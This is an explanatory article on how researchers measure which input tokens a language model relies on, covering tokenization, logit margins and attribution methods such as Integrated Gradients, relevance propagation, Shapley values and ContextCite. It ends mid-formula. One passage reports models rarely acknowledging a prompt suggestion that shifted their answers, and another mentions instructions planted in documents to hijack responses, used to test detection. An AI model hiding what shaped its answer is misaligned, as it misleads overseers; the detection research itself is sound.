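# Which input tokens language models rely on, and why small edits can flip their outputs

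## Tokens, predictions and what it means to rely on a token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Researchers who study input reliance try to determine which tokens in the text a given output depends on. The question is partly practical, because an edit that no reader would think important can change the model's answer.

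*perturber* (Tran, 2026), a paper on a tool for making controlled edits to text, gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. A model correctly answered "Wind" to the question "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" When the first "of" was mistyped as "off", it answered "Snow". The answer options were the same both times, and a second model rated the two questions equal in meaning. Tran picked this case by hand to illustrate the tool, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen. Over 1,172 questions, swapping easily confused words lowered accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average, a net loss of about ten correct answers, while around fifty answers changed on each model.

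Testing a model on one fixed wording misses those fifty changes and may also produce the wrong ranking of models. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could put any model they compared in first place by changing only the character between the examples in the prompt. Small edits also occur in deployment, where users make typos such as "off" for "of".

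### From text to tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. In an example from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), the tokenizer of OLMo2-1B, a small open model, splits "Hello wor" into "Hello" (number 9906) and " wor" (number 4191), with the space in the second token. Such vocabularies contain many words twice, with and without a leading space. *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that the two entries have different numbers and different internal representations, although a reader sees the same word.

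A one-character edit can therefore change the token sequence in different ways. It may replace one token and leave the rest alone; in one of Tran's confusable-word cases, the count stayed at 20 tokens. It may also move the boundaries between tokens. Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TokDrift*, added a space after the dot in ".factorial", which makes no difference to a compiler. The pieces ".factor" and "ial" became "." and " factorial", and a model that had translated the program wrongly into another programming language now translated it correctly. Across many such rewrites, the most accurate of the nine models they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, went from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 6.09% of the inputs that a rewrite changed.

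An added space can change one model's input and leave another's unchanged, depending on the tokenizer. *TokSuite* (2025) describes tokenizers that fold tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces into a single space, and others that preserve them all.

### From tokens to a score

The model looks up each token's number in a table and gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting hidden state for that position in the text. The model then passes the hidden states through a stack of layers (Qwen3-32B has 64), and each layer updates them in two steps.

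The first step is attention, which moves information between positions. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. To update position i, it takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position up to and including i, divides by the square root of the key's dimension, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It multiplies the value at each of those positions by its weight, sums the results, and adds the sum to the hidden state at i. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) compares this to a lookup, with queries as cues, keys as an index and values as the stored content. The second step is a small network that transforms each position separately.

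Information flows only forward through the text, so only the last position can draw on all of it. The model multiplies that position's final hidden state by a large matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The system picks the highest-scoring token, or samples one, and appends it to the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes generation as the same function applied repeatedly to a growing sequence. A token changed early in an answer is therefore part of the input for every later step.

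In multiple-choice tests, researchers often compare the logits of the answer letters instead of having the model generate an answer. They still have to decide how to handle spaces, since "A" and " A" are separate tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that a widely used evaluation framework treats the space after "Answer:" inconsistently across datasets.

### The logit margin

The logit margin is the score of the model's chosen output minus the score of the runner-up. In an invented example, "Wind" has a logit of 6.2 and "Snow" has 6.0, so the margin is 0.2. If an edit raises "Snow" by 0.3 and doesn't change "Wind", the margin of "Wind" over "Snow" becomes −0.1 and the answer flips. If these are the only two options, the probability of "Wind" falls only from 55% to 47.5%. With a margin of 3, the same edit would not have changed the answer.

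An edit that raises both logits equally doesn't change which is higher. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows that the chosen token changes if and only if some rival's logit gains on the leader's by more than the original gap between them.

A model's top prediction can change even when the text doesn't, because running a text in a batch with others alters the rounding in the computer's arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compares 32,640 prediction steps of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, run alone and in batches of 32. The top choice flipped at 62 steps, all of them among the 1,405 where the two leading logits were less than 0.05 apart.

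Edits to the text have larger effects, and the pattern is similar but looser. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French test questions or added keyboard typos. They sorted each model's originally correct answers by margin, measured in probabilities. The quarter with the smallest margins accounted for between 63% and 97% of the answers that became wrong, depending on the model and the number of edits. In one example, Qwen3-14B correctly answered 300 to a question that amounts to dividing 30,000 by 10 twice. With a few accents removed, the model still chose 300 but by a smaller lead, and removing one more accent changed its answer.

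In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well the margin predicts such failures. They calculated the margin on the original wording of exam questions, subtracting the highest logit among the wrong answers from the logit of the correct one. They then used it to rank rewrites of the questions by how likely they were to make Qwen3-32B fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the margin alone scored 0.869. An estimate that also used the change in a hidden state halfway through the model, and the local slope of the margin there, scored 0.683.

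A flip is therefore weak evidence of how much the edited token contributes, because it also depends on how narrow the top answer's lead was before the edit. The change in that lead is better evidence than whether the answer flipped.

### Function, content and syntax tokens

Linguists distinguish words that mainly serve a grammatical purpose from words that carry specific meaning. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) apply this distinction to tokens in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*. Their function tokens are roughly the grammatical words, such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions, together with punctuation marks. In "The committee approved the plan, but the mayor refused.", the function tokens are all three instances of "the", the comma, "but" and the full stop. The content tokens are "committee", "approved", "plan", "mayor" and "refused".

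The label "function token" describes a token's grammatical role, not its importance. In the precipitation question, "NOT" is a function token, but removing it changes the right answer.

Program code has a similar split. In the line `if (count > 0) { total = total + 1; }` the syntax tokens are `if`, the brackets, the semicolon and the operators `>`, `=` and `+`. The programmer chose the names `count` and `total`. The numbers are values and behave more like content. In the code studied in *Natural Is the Best* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), brackets, separators and operators made up 51.38% of the tokens, and variables made up 15.48%. *CODEPROMPTZIP* (2025) uses a finer scheme that sorts code into symbols, structure words such as `for`, identifiers, method signatures and method calls. These classes don't match the simpler division exactly, because a signature like `calculate(int x)` contains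 both names and brackets.

A compiler splits code into the units of the programming language's grammar, so it always reads `x+1` as a name, an operator and a number. A model's tokenizer does not follow these units. In the example from Li and colleagues, the piece ".factor" joins an operator to half a name, so it is neither.

The tokens a model relies on can differ from the tokens that determine the correct answer, and only experiments on the model can show which ones it relies on. For example, consistently renaming a program's variables does not change its behaviour, so the correct answer to a question about that behaviour stays the same. Yet when *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) replaced informative names with uninformative or misleading ones, the models' conclusions about the code sometimes changed.

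### What "relies on" can mean

The statement that a model relies on a token has at least three meanings, and each calls for a different experiment.

Local sensitivity means that the output changes when the token is altered slightly or replaced with a similar one. Introducing the typo "off" tests this by comparing the original with one similar alternative while everything else stays the same.

Necessity means that the output is lost when the token is gone. Sufficiency means that the output survives when only the token, or a chosen set of tokens, remains. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of model outputs, turns both into measurements. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full input x, and let r be the chosen tokens. Then:

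- comprehensiveness, the measure of necessity, is p(x) − p(x without r), and a large value means that the model needed those tokens;
- sufficiency is p(x) − p(r alone), and a value near zero means that those tokens were enough.

Some later work, including *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020), reverses the sign of the second measure so that high scores are good on both. When people mark the evidence for an answer, they show which words they would use themselves. The same paper warns that these words may score poorly on either measure.

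A token can be enough to produce a prediction without being necessary for it, or the reverse. If a model that labels reviews as positive or negative is given "Awful plot, awful acting", either "awful" would probably be enough for a negative label, but neither is necessary, because removing one leaves the other. In "The acting was not good", the word "not" is necessary for the negative label but is weak evidence for it by itself.

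Sensitivity and necessity can also differ. As a control, Yu and colleagues deleted the same words they had altered in their main test. Over all the test questions, deletion did more damage. For Gemma-3-4B at the heavier level of editing, altering the words lowered the margin of the correct answer by 0.11 on average, while deleting them lowered it by 0.42 (these margins are differences in log-probability). But among the 178 questions where alteration had turned a right answer wrong, alteration lowered the margin by 3.54 and deletion by about 2.02. Gemma-3-12B showed the same pattern, while for the other four models the difference on flipped questions was too uncertain to show which edit did more damage. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the relative harm of alteration, since those 178 questions were selected because alteration hurt them. Even so, a misspelt word can do harm that its absence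 would not. The model was sensitive to the word's form, and much of the damage came from what the typo introduced rather than from the loss of the original word.

Sufficiency is the hardest of the three to interpret, because a few isolated tokens make a strange input. The word "precipitation" alone, for example, is not a question. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), models given both a commonsense question and a written explanation were 5 to 12% more accurate than models given only the explanation, since the explanations were meant to be read with the question. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) concludes that sufficiency scores largely reflect the effect of the omitted context. A poor score may therefore mean that the chosen tokens were irrelevant, or that they mattered only in combination with the rest of the input.

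### Which token, and which position

All of these tests change the text. Other experiments leave the text unchanged and change a hidden state instead, which shows the position and layer at which the model holds the information it uses.

Attention moves information between token positions, so whether a model relies on a token is a separate question from whether it relies on the hidden state at that token's position. In "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", the hidden state at the question mark may carry information about "NOT" and "precipitation" by the middle layers. Damaging that state could ruin the answer even if the question mark itself contributes almost nothing.

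Researchers study stored information by patching, or copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another, and by ablation, or removing or blanking that state. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) uses 3,600 pairs of conversations that differ only in whether one token is "Yes" or "No", so any difference in the model's next answer must start from that token. Two checks confirm that the method tracks this difference. Patching from the token's initial vector onwards should give a result of 1, and the results across models ranged from 0.996 to 1.005. Ablation at every layer gave results within 0.004 of the expected 0. These checks establish where the difference enters, but finding where the model later keeps it requires patching single layers and positions.

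Such patches also have limits. Hu and colleagues studied 27 cases where a rewrite had made Qwen3-32B answer a reasoning question wrongly. They shifted the output of one attention component in layer 54, at the last position only, along the difference between the original wording and the rewrite. This repaired 13 of the 27 cases, while 108 shifts in random directions repaired none. The component clearly carries information that the answer depends on. But the rewrite had also changed the hidden states at other positions, which later layers also use, and Hu and colleagues caution that patching one state need not have the same effect as changing the whole prompt.

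Deleting a token does not by itself show whether a model relies on the token or on information stored at its position. When an experimenter removes a full stop, the model loses a punctuation mark and also a position where earlier layers may have gathered information about the whole sentence. Either loss could explain a drop in accuracy.

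## Attribution from gradients

Gradient methods score tokens without deleting or replacing any. The researcher picks one number the model computed, F, and calculates how F depends on each input token's embedding, the vector the model looks up for that token.

F is usually the logit of the output the model chose. The logit margin is a better choice for explaining why an answer might flip, because a token that raises the logits of "Wind" and "Snow" equally contributes nothing to the margin.

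### The gradient and the gradient times the input

If the embedding e_i of token i is a list of 4,096 numbers, the gradient ∂F/∂e_i is also a list of 4,096 numbers. Each one is the rate at which F changes as the matching number in the embedding increases. A backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, produces the gradients for all tokens at once. The length of each gradient vector then gives one score per token:

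gradient score of token i = ‖∂F/∂e_i‖

This is a form of local sensitivity, but to tiny shifts in the embedding that no edit to the text can make. Replacing "of" with "off" jumps from one vector to another. The gradient at "of" predicts the effect of that jump only if F changes at a steady rate in between. (Attackers use the same prediction to choose harmful edits.)

A length has no sign, so this score can't separate tokens that support the output from tokens that count against it. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a signed score:

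gradient times input for token i = e_i · ∂F/∂e_i

In a linear model, F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, the gradient with respect to x₁ is w₁, so the product of gradient and input, w₁x₁, is exactly what x₁ adds to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore calls this product a reasonable starting point for other networks. In a nonlinear model, the product estimates how much F would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slope stayed constant.

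### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues show how that assumption fails with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

In the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Both scores give x no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

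The same can happen with text. If a film review contains ten words of praise and the model already gives "positive" a probability near 1, a small change to any one of those words may barely affect that probability. Using the gradient of the logit instead avoids the flattening caused by the final softmax, but units inside the model can still saturate.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients on the way from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from one to the other. By the chain rule, F changes along this line at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i. Integrating that rate gives the total change:

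F(x) − F(x′) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Each term of the sum is the Integrated Gradients score of one input number, and a token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding. By this equation, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the input and on the baseline, a property called completeness.

In the saturation example, x′ = 0 and x = 2, so the path is 2α. The gradient is 1 in the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 in the second half. The integral of the gradient over α is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

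In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total of the scores within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by adding up the scores and comparing the total with the correct value.

Integrated Gradients can expose a spurious correlation. In a model that predicted what type of answer a question called for, it attributed predictions of a number to "how many", which is a reasonable cue. It also showed that the model used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

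Integrated gradients can give an input a score of zero even when the output depends on it. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is the smaller of the two, so it gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Yet setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output to zero. The Shapley method, which averages each input's effect over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each of them ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

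They also prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several such uniqueness proofs and points out that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs make Integrated Gradients a natural choice within that class, but they don't show which meaning of reliance a researcher should measure.

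### The baseline for text

The baseline can affect the scores as much as the input does. In the saturation example, with the same function and input, a baseline of 0.5 gives x a score of 0.5, because the output at that baseline is already 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives x a score of 0.

A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros, which corresponds to no token, and argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. In their translation example, they zero every embedding except those of the start and end markers, so those two markers can receive no attribution. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, instead use the embedding of the end-of-text token as the baseline.

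The choice of baseline matters especially for function tokens. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero wherever the input matches the baseline. If a researcher used the embedding of a full stop as the baseline at every position, every full stop in the text would score zero, however much the model depended on it. Another difficulty is that the points between two embeddings generally match no token, and the model may never have processed anything like them in training.

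### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of the layer below and continues down layer by layer to the input. Researchers call the divided quantity relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) states the governing principle that the contributions in each layer add up to the logit of the prediction.

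Where a layer computes weighted sums, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If two inputs contributed 4 and 2 to a unit that holds 3 units of relevance, they receive 2 and 1. In general, with z_j as the total at unit j and ε as a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i W_ij / (z_j + ε)) × R_j

A function such as ReLU that turns one number into one number passes its relevance straight back.

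Attention and normalisation don't fit this rule. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified them as the main reasons why gradient explanations of these models are unreliable. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out a rule for each operation:

- Attention multiplies a weight by a value. Neither factor contributes anything without the other, so each gets half of the relevance.
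- The softmax that produces the attention weights gives equal, nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Part of its output therefore can't be traced to any input, and a constant term absorbs that share.
- Normalisation divides a hidden state by a measure of its own size. A straight-line approximation would leave 99% of the relevance in a constant term. The rule treats the divisor as a fixed number, as *XAI for Transformers* had proposed, and passes the relevance back unchanged.

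Implementing this takes little more than an ordinary backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes relevance as the input times a gradient computed with changed rules at attention and normalisation layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the record of operations that standard software already keeps for computing gradients, so the rules don't have to be rewritten for each model.

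Achtibat and colleagues tested the attribution scores by blanking tokens in order of importance. On film reviews, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, AttnLRP got 2.50, Integrated Gradients 1.23, gradient times input 0.12 and random scores about zero. On next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles, the first three methods got 10.93, 4.05 and 0.18.

The same backward pass also scores the intermediate hidden states, which helps to distinguish a token's influence from that of the information stored at its position. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", Achtibat and colleagues traced the prediction "Arctic" to a unit in layer 17 of a small model, Phi-1.5, that responds to text about cold. When they switched off that unit and amplified one associated with sweets, the model's output described ice bears in a candy store.

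The main objection is that relevance depends on how a calculation is arranged. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, splitting relevance equally at each multiplication gives 12 to the 4 and 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The gradients are the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero always reduces the product from 24 to 0. In two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in a different order, AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. The same test can't be run on a standard transformer, because the softmax between the two multiplications prevents regrouping them.

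You et al. also compared the scores with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT, an older and smaller language model. On short film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. An earlier variant that skips the softmax and passes relevance only through the values reached 0.52. Achtibat et al. had found that variant worse than AttnLRP on LLaMA 2, so the ranking depends on the model and the test. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing versions of LRP ignored how transformers encode token order, and so lost some of the relevance they were supposed to conserve.

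### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, send a vector backwards through the model instead of a set of relevance scores. Their method runs the model forward once and stores the intermediate values. It then takes the vector for the output token of interest from the matrix that produces the logits, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and carries it back through the layers with the stored values held fixed. This gives each input position its own version of the vector. Each input token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the version at its position.

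The vector passes back through an attention layer by three routes. The value route credits a token for the content that attention moved, the key route for attracting attention, and the query route for directing attention from its own position. The query route could credit a full stop for collecting information about its sentence, even if the mark itself means little. Jantsch and colleagues give half the weight to the value route and a quarter to each of the others, and use a similar even split in the small network that follows attention. On film reviews, this weighting scored 38.26, compared with 27.44 for the value route alone and 6.54 for the key and query routes alone.

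The methods were compared on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by blanking the top-scoring tokens, to test whether they are necessary, and by keeping only those tokens, to test whether they are sufficient. The table gives the combined score, where higher is better.

| Method | Completing facts | Answering from a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
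| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The raw gradient did worse than random on two of the three tasks, and gradient times input clearly beat random on only one. Ranking tokens by either score is therefore poor evidence of what this kind of model relies on.

A method that splits up the hidden states during the forward pass did better than the new method at completing facts on Qwen3-4B, and simple average attention did better on film reviews with Llama 2. Jantsch and colleagues borrowed the softmax rule from AttnLRP but did not compare their method with it, so the results don't show which is better. The borrowed rule also breaks completeness, losing about 2.3% at each layer. Because the method explains a single logit, it misses tokens that help an answer by lowering the logits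 of competing answers.

### When the model writes out its reasoning

All these methods explain one output token at a time. But many models write intermediate steps before they answer, and a prompt token can influence the answer through those steps.

Suppose a prompt says that a box holds 3 rows of 4 apples and that Ana eats 2. The model writes "12", then "10". To produce "10", it may rely mostly on its own "12" and hardly at all on the "3 rows of 4" in the prompt. The gradient of the final answer is calculated with "12" as fixed input, like the prompt. It doesn't continue back through the step that produced "12", because choosing a token is a discrete choice with no useful gradient.

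Walker and Ewetz handle this with an attribution graph, in a method called CAGE:

1. For each generated token, an existing method such as Integrated Gradients scores every earlier token, both in the prompt and in the generated text.
2. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token add up to one.
3. It multiplies the scores along every chain of tokens that leads from the prompt to the answer, and adds up the chains.

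If A is the table of rescaled scores, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, where A² covers chains of two links and A³ covers chains of three. The sum ends because only earlier tokens can influence a token, and it equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

In the apple example, suppose that 0.9 of the score for "12" comes from "3 rows of 4" and 0.1 from "eats 2" (these numbers are invented). For "10", suppose that 0.1 comes from "3 rows of 4", 0.3 from "eats 2" and 0.6 from "12". Going by direct scores alone, "eats 2" is three times as important to "10" as "3 rows of 4". Adding the influence that passes through "12" gives "3 rows of 4" a total of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and "eats 2" a total of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

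Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores on two datasets, one of multi-step questions and one in which the model had to repeat facts from a list. They tested two models with five underlying methods and two measures of faithfulness, for a total of 40 comparisons. CAGE scored better in all 40, by 11% on average and 30% at most. It also scored better in all 40 further comparisons on arithmetic problems, by 16% on average.

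These wins are not fully independent, because they share models, data and closely related measures, and some are tiny. When CAGE used Integrated Gradients on the list task, one of the two error scores for Qwen 3 8B fell only from 0.210 to 0.202. When it used scores from replacing sentences, the same measure fell from 0.207 to 0.159. A separate test measured how evenly the scores were spread over the sentences needed to solve an arithmetic problem. CAGE won 17 of those 20 comparisons, and all three losses were with underlying methods that use Integrated Gradients.

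Walker and Ewetz evaluated CAGE only on whole sentences, so their results don't test whether it can pick out a single token, such as a comma or a "not". CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes any token that made an output less likely. They tried keeping the negative scores, but the totals became unstable and less faithful.

Generated tokens can be influential even if they have little meaning. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding a suggestion to prompts shifted the models' answers, although the models seldom acknowledged it in their written reasoning. Tokens with little meaning often had high attribution scores. For example, the indent token ranked in the top 5% of scores in 29.5% of its occurrences. In one example, a change at such a token was enough to shift the output towards the suggested answer.

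### Cost and access

The table gives the cost of explaining one output token, or one whole answer in the case of CAGE.

| Method | Passes through the model | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | No fixed total |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | The output, if the model is linear with no constant term |
| Integrated Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 of each | Output minus baseline output |
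| AttnLRP | 1 forward, 1 backward (2 forward in a memory-saving version) | The logit, less what constant terms absorb |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | The logit, less a loss at each softmax |
| CAGE | The underlying method's passes for every generated token | 1 for each output token explained |

CAGE with 20-step Integrated Gradients needs about 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes for a 200-token answer. Layer-wise Target Propagation takes little compute even on long texts because the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of tokens it scores. On the passage questions, Jantsch and colleagues' method took 129 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while patching each component separately took 5,371 seconds.

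Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so people who can reach a model only through a company's interface can't do it. They usually receive text, and sometimes token probabilities. CAGE still works for them if the interface returns the probability of a given text, because CAGE can use scores computed by replacing parts of the input. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) also uses only forward passes to estimate how the steps of a written argument affect later ones, and the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of steps.

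## Attribution from removing or replacing tokens

Instead of predicting the effect of an edit from a gradient, a researcher can make the edit, run the model again and compare the two outputs. Testing edits this way doesn't require the model's weights, but it usually takes many more runs.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest version removes one token at a time. If F(x) is the output of interest on the full text, such as the logit margin, then:

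leave-one-out score of token i = F(x) − F(x without token i)

If F is the probability of the original answer, this is ERASER's comprehensiveness measure applied to a single token. Scoring every token in a text of n tokens takes n + 1 model runs.

The researcher has to decide what "without" means:

- Deletion takes the token out and closes the gap. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete whole sentences. Deleting a single word often leaves broken grammar, moves every later token to a new position and can change how the tokenizer cuts the neighbouring text.
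- Masking puts a neutral marker in the token's place, so the other tokens stay where they were. BERT and its relatives met such a marker in training, but most chat models did not, and heavily masked text is unlike training data for either kind.
- Substitution puts in a plausible alternative. The text stays fluent, but the score depends on the alternative. In the precipitation question, replacing "NOT" with "never" would barely change the meaning, while replacing it with "also" would reverse it.

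Replacing a token measures the output's local sensitivity to that token, while deleting or masking it measures whether the token is necessary for the output. Yu and colleagues compared typos with deletions and showed that the two measures can differ widely for the same words.

The size of the text unit being scored also matters. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (*CafGa*, 2025) note that scoring single words takes a lot of computation on long texts and misses meaning that spans several words. Scoring whole sentences avoids both problems but can't show the effect of a comma.

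### Shapley values

Leave-one-out gives misleading totals when tokens overlap or depend on each other. Suppose F is 1 if the model gives a certain answer and 0 otherwise, and only two tokens matter.

| Tokens kept | F if either token is enough | F if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If either of two tokens is enough for the model to give the answer, removing one changes nothing, so each scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though removing both loses the answer. If both tokens are needed, removing either one loses the answer, so each scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the scores add up to 2, twice the total effect of removing both.

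Shapley values, which come from game theory, make the tokens' scores add up to the total change in F. The calculation starts with no tokens and adds them one at a time. Each token's score is the change in F when it is added, averaged over every possible order. If either token is enough, the first one added gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both are needed, the second one added gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each token comes first in half of the orders, so each averages ½ in both cases.

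For n tokens, the Shapley value of token i is:

φ_i = Σ_T [t! (n − 1 − t)! / n!] × (F(T with i) − F(T))

The sum runs over every set T of the other tokens, t is the number of tokens in T, and F(T) is the model's output given only the tokens in T. The fraction in square brackets is the share of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in T come before i. The scores add up to the output on the full text minus the output on the empty or fully masked text, much as Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference between the output on the text and the output on a baseline.

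Each token can be present or absent, so applying the formula to n tokens requires the model's output for 2ⁿ sets. Twenty tokens require 1,048,576 runs, and 100 require about 10³⁰. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, ran every set only for inputs with at most 25 parts. For longer texts, researchers average over a random sample of orders or use KernelSHAP, which estimates all the scores with one regression. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), the number of model runs is the main bottleneck for such estimates.

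Shapley values also don't show whether deleting a single token will change the answer. They give each token ½ in both of the cases above, although deleting one token changes the answer in only one of them. Leave-one-out gives each token a score of 1 in that case and 0 in the other. It is therefore the better guide to whether a single deletion will flip an answer, though researchers who want to divide credit for the answer among tokens have reason to prefer Shapley values.

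### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

LIME, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, removes random sets of tokens and fits a simple formula to the results:

F ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n

Here v_i is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight w_i is the token's score. The fit can require fewer model runs if it includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, a technique called the lasso. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which makes sense if only a few parts of the text matter.

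ContextCite applies this approach to documents that a language model uses to answer a question:

1. It splits the documents into units, usually sentences.
2. It deletes a random set of sentences, with every possible set equally likely, and computes the probability p that the model would produce its original response from what remains.
3. It converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), because a straight-line formula can't respect the limits of 0 and 1.
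4. After repeating this, usually 32 to 256 times, it fits the lasso and reports the weights.

In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 random deletions to score 98 sentences about Antarctica. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but only two sentences had much effect. The response probabilities fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

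The researchers tested ContextCite on summaries and answers by two models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradient size, text similarity and leave-one-out. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. In another test, the researchers planted instructions in the documents to hijack the model's response. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of cases.

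A high score means that a sentence influenced the response, not that the sentence supports it. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should score highly. When ContextCite explains one statement in a longer response, it keeps the earlier statements fixed, so it misses influence that passed through those statements. CAGE addresses this problem by following chains of generated tokens.

A linear formula can't represent either of the two small cases exactly. The best fit gives each token a weight of ½, with a constant of ¼ if either token is enough and −¼ if both are needed. If either is enough, the fit predicts 1.25 when both tokens are present, although the true output is 1. In both cases, the fit accounts for two-thirds of the variation in F, and more runs can't improve that.

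Randomly keeping or deleting each token with equal probability also removes about half of the text each time. A formula that predicts the model's output on these inputs may poorly predict the effect of removing one comma from an otherwise intact prompt.

### Scoring interactions between tokens

An interaction score measures what two tokens do together beyond what they do separately:

interaction = F(both) − F(first only) − F(second only) + F(neither)

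The score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 if either token is enough, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 if both are needed. A negative score therefore means the tokens are redundant, and a positive score means they work in combination. In longer texts, the Shapley version averages the score over different sets of surrounding tokens.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need to score words jointly with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but the praise comes from the two words together. "Fails" alone would count against the film, and masking "never" changed the model's rating from positive to negative.

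The number of possible groups grows quickly. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. SPEX avoids checking them all by writing the model's output as a sum with one coefficient c(T) for each group of tokens T:

F(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S∩T| × c(T)

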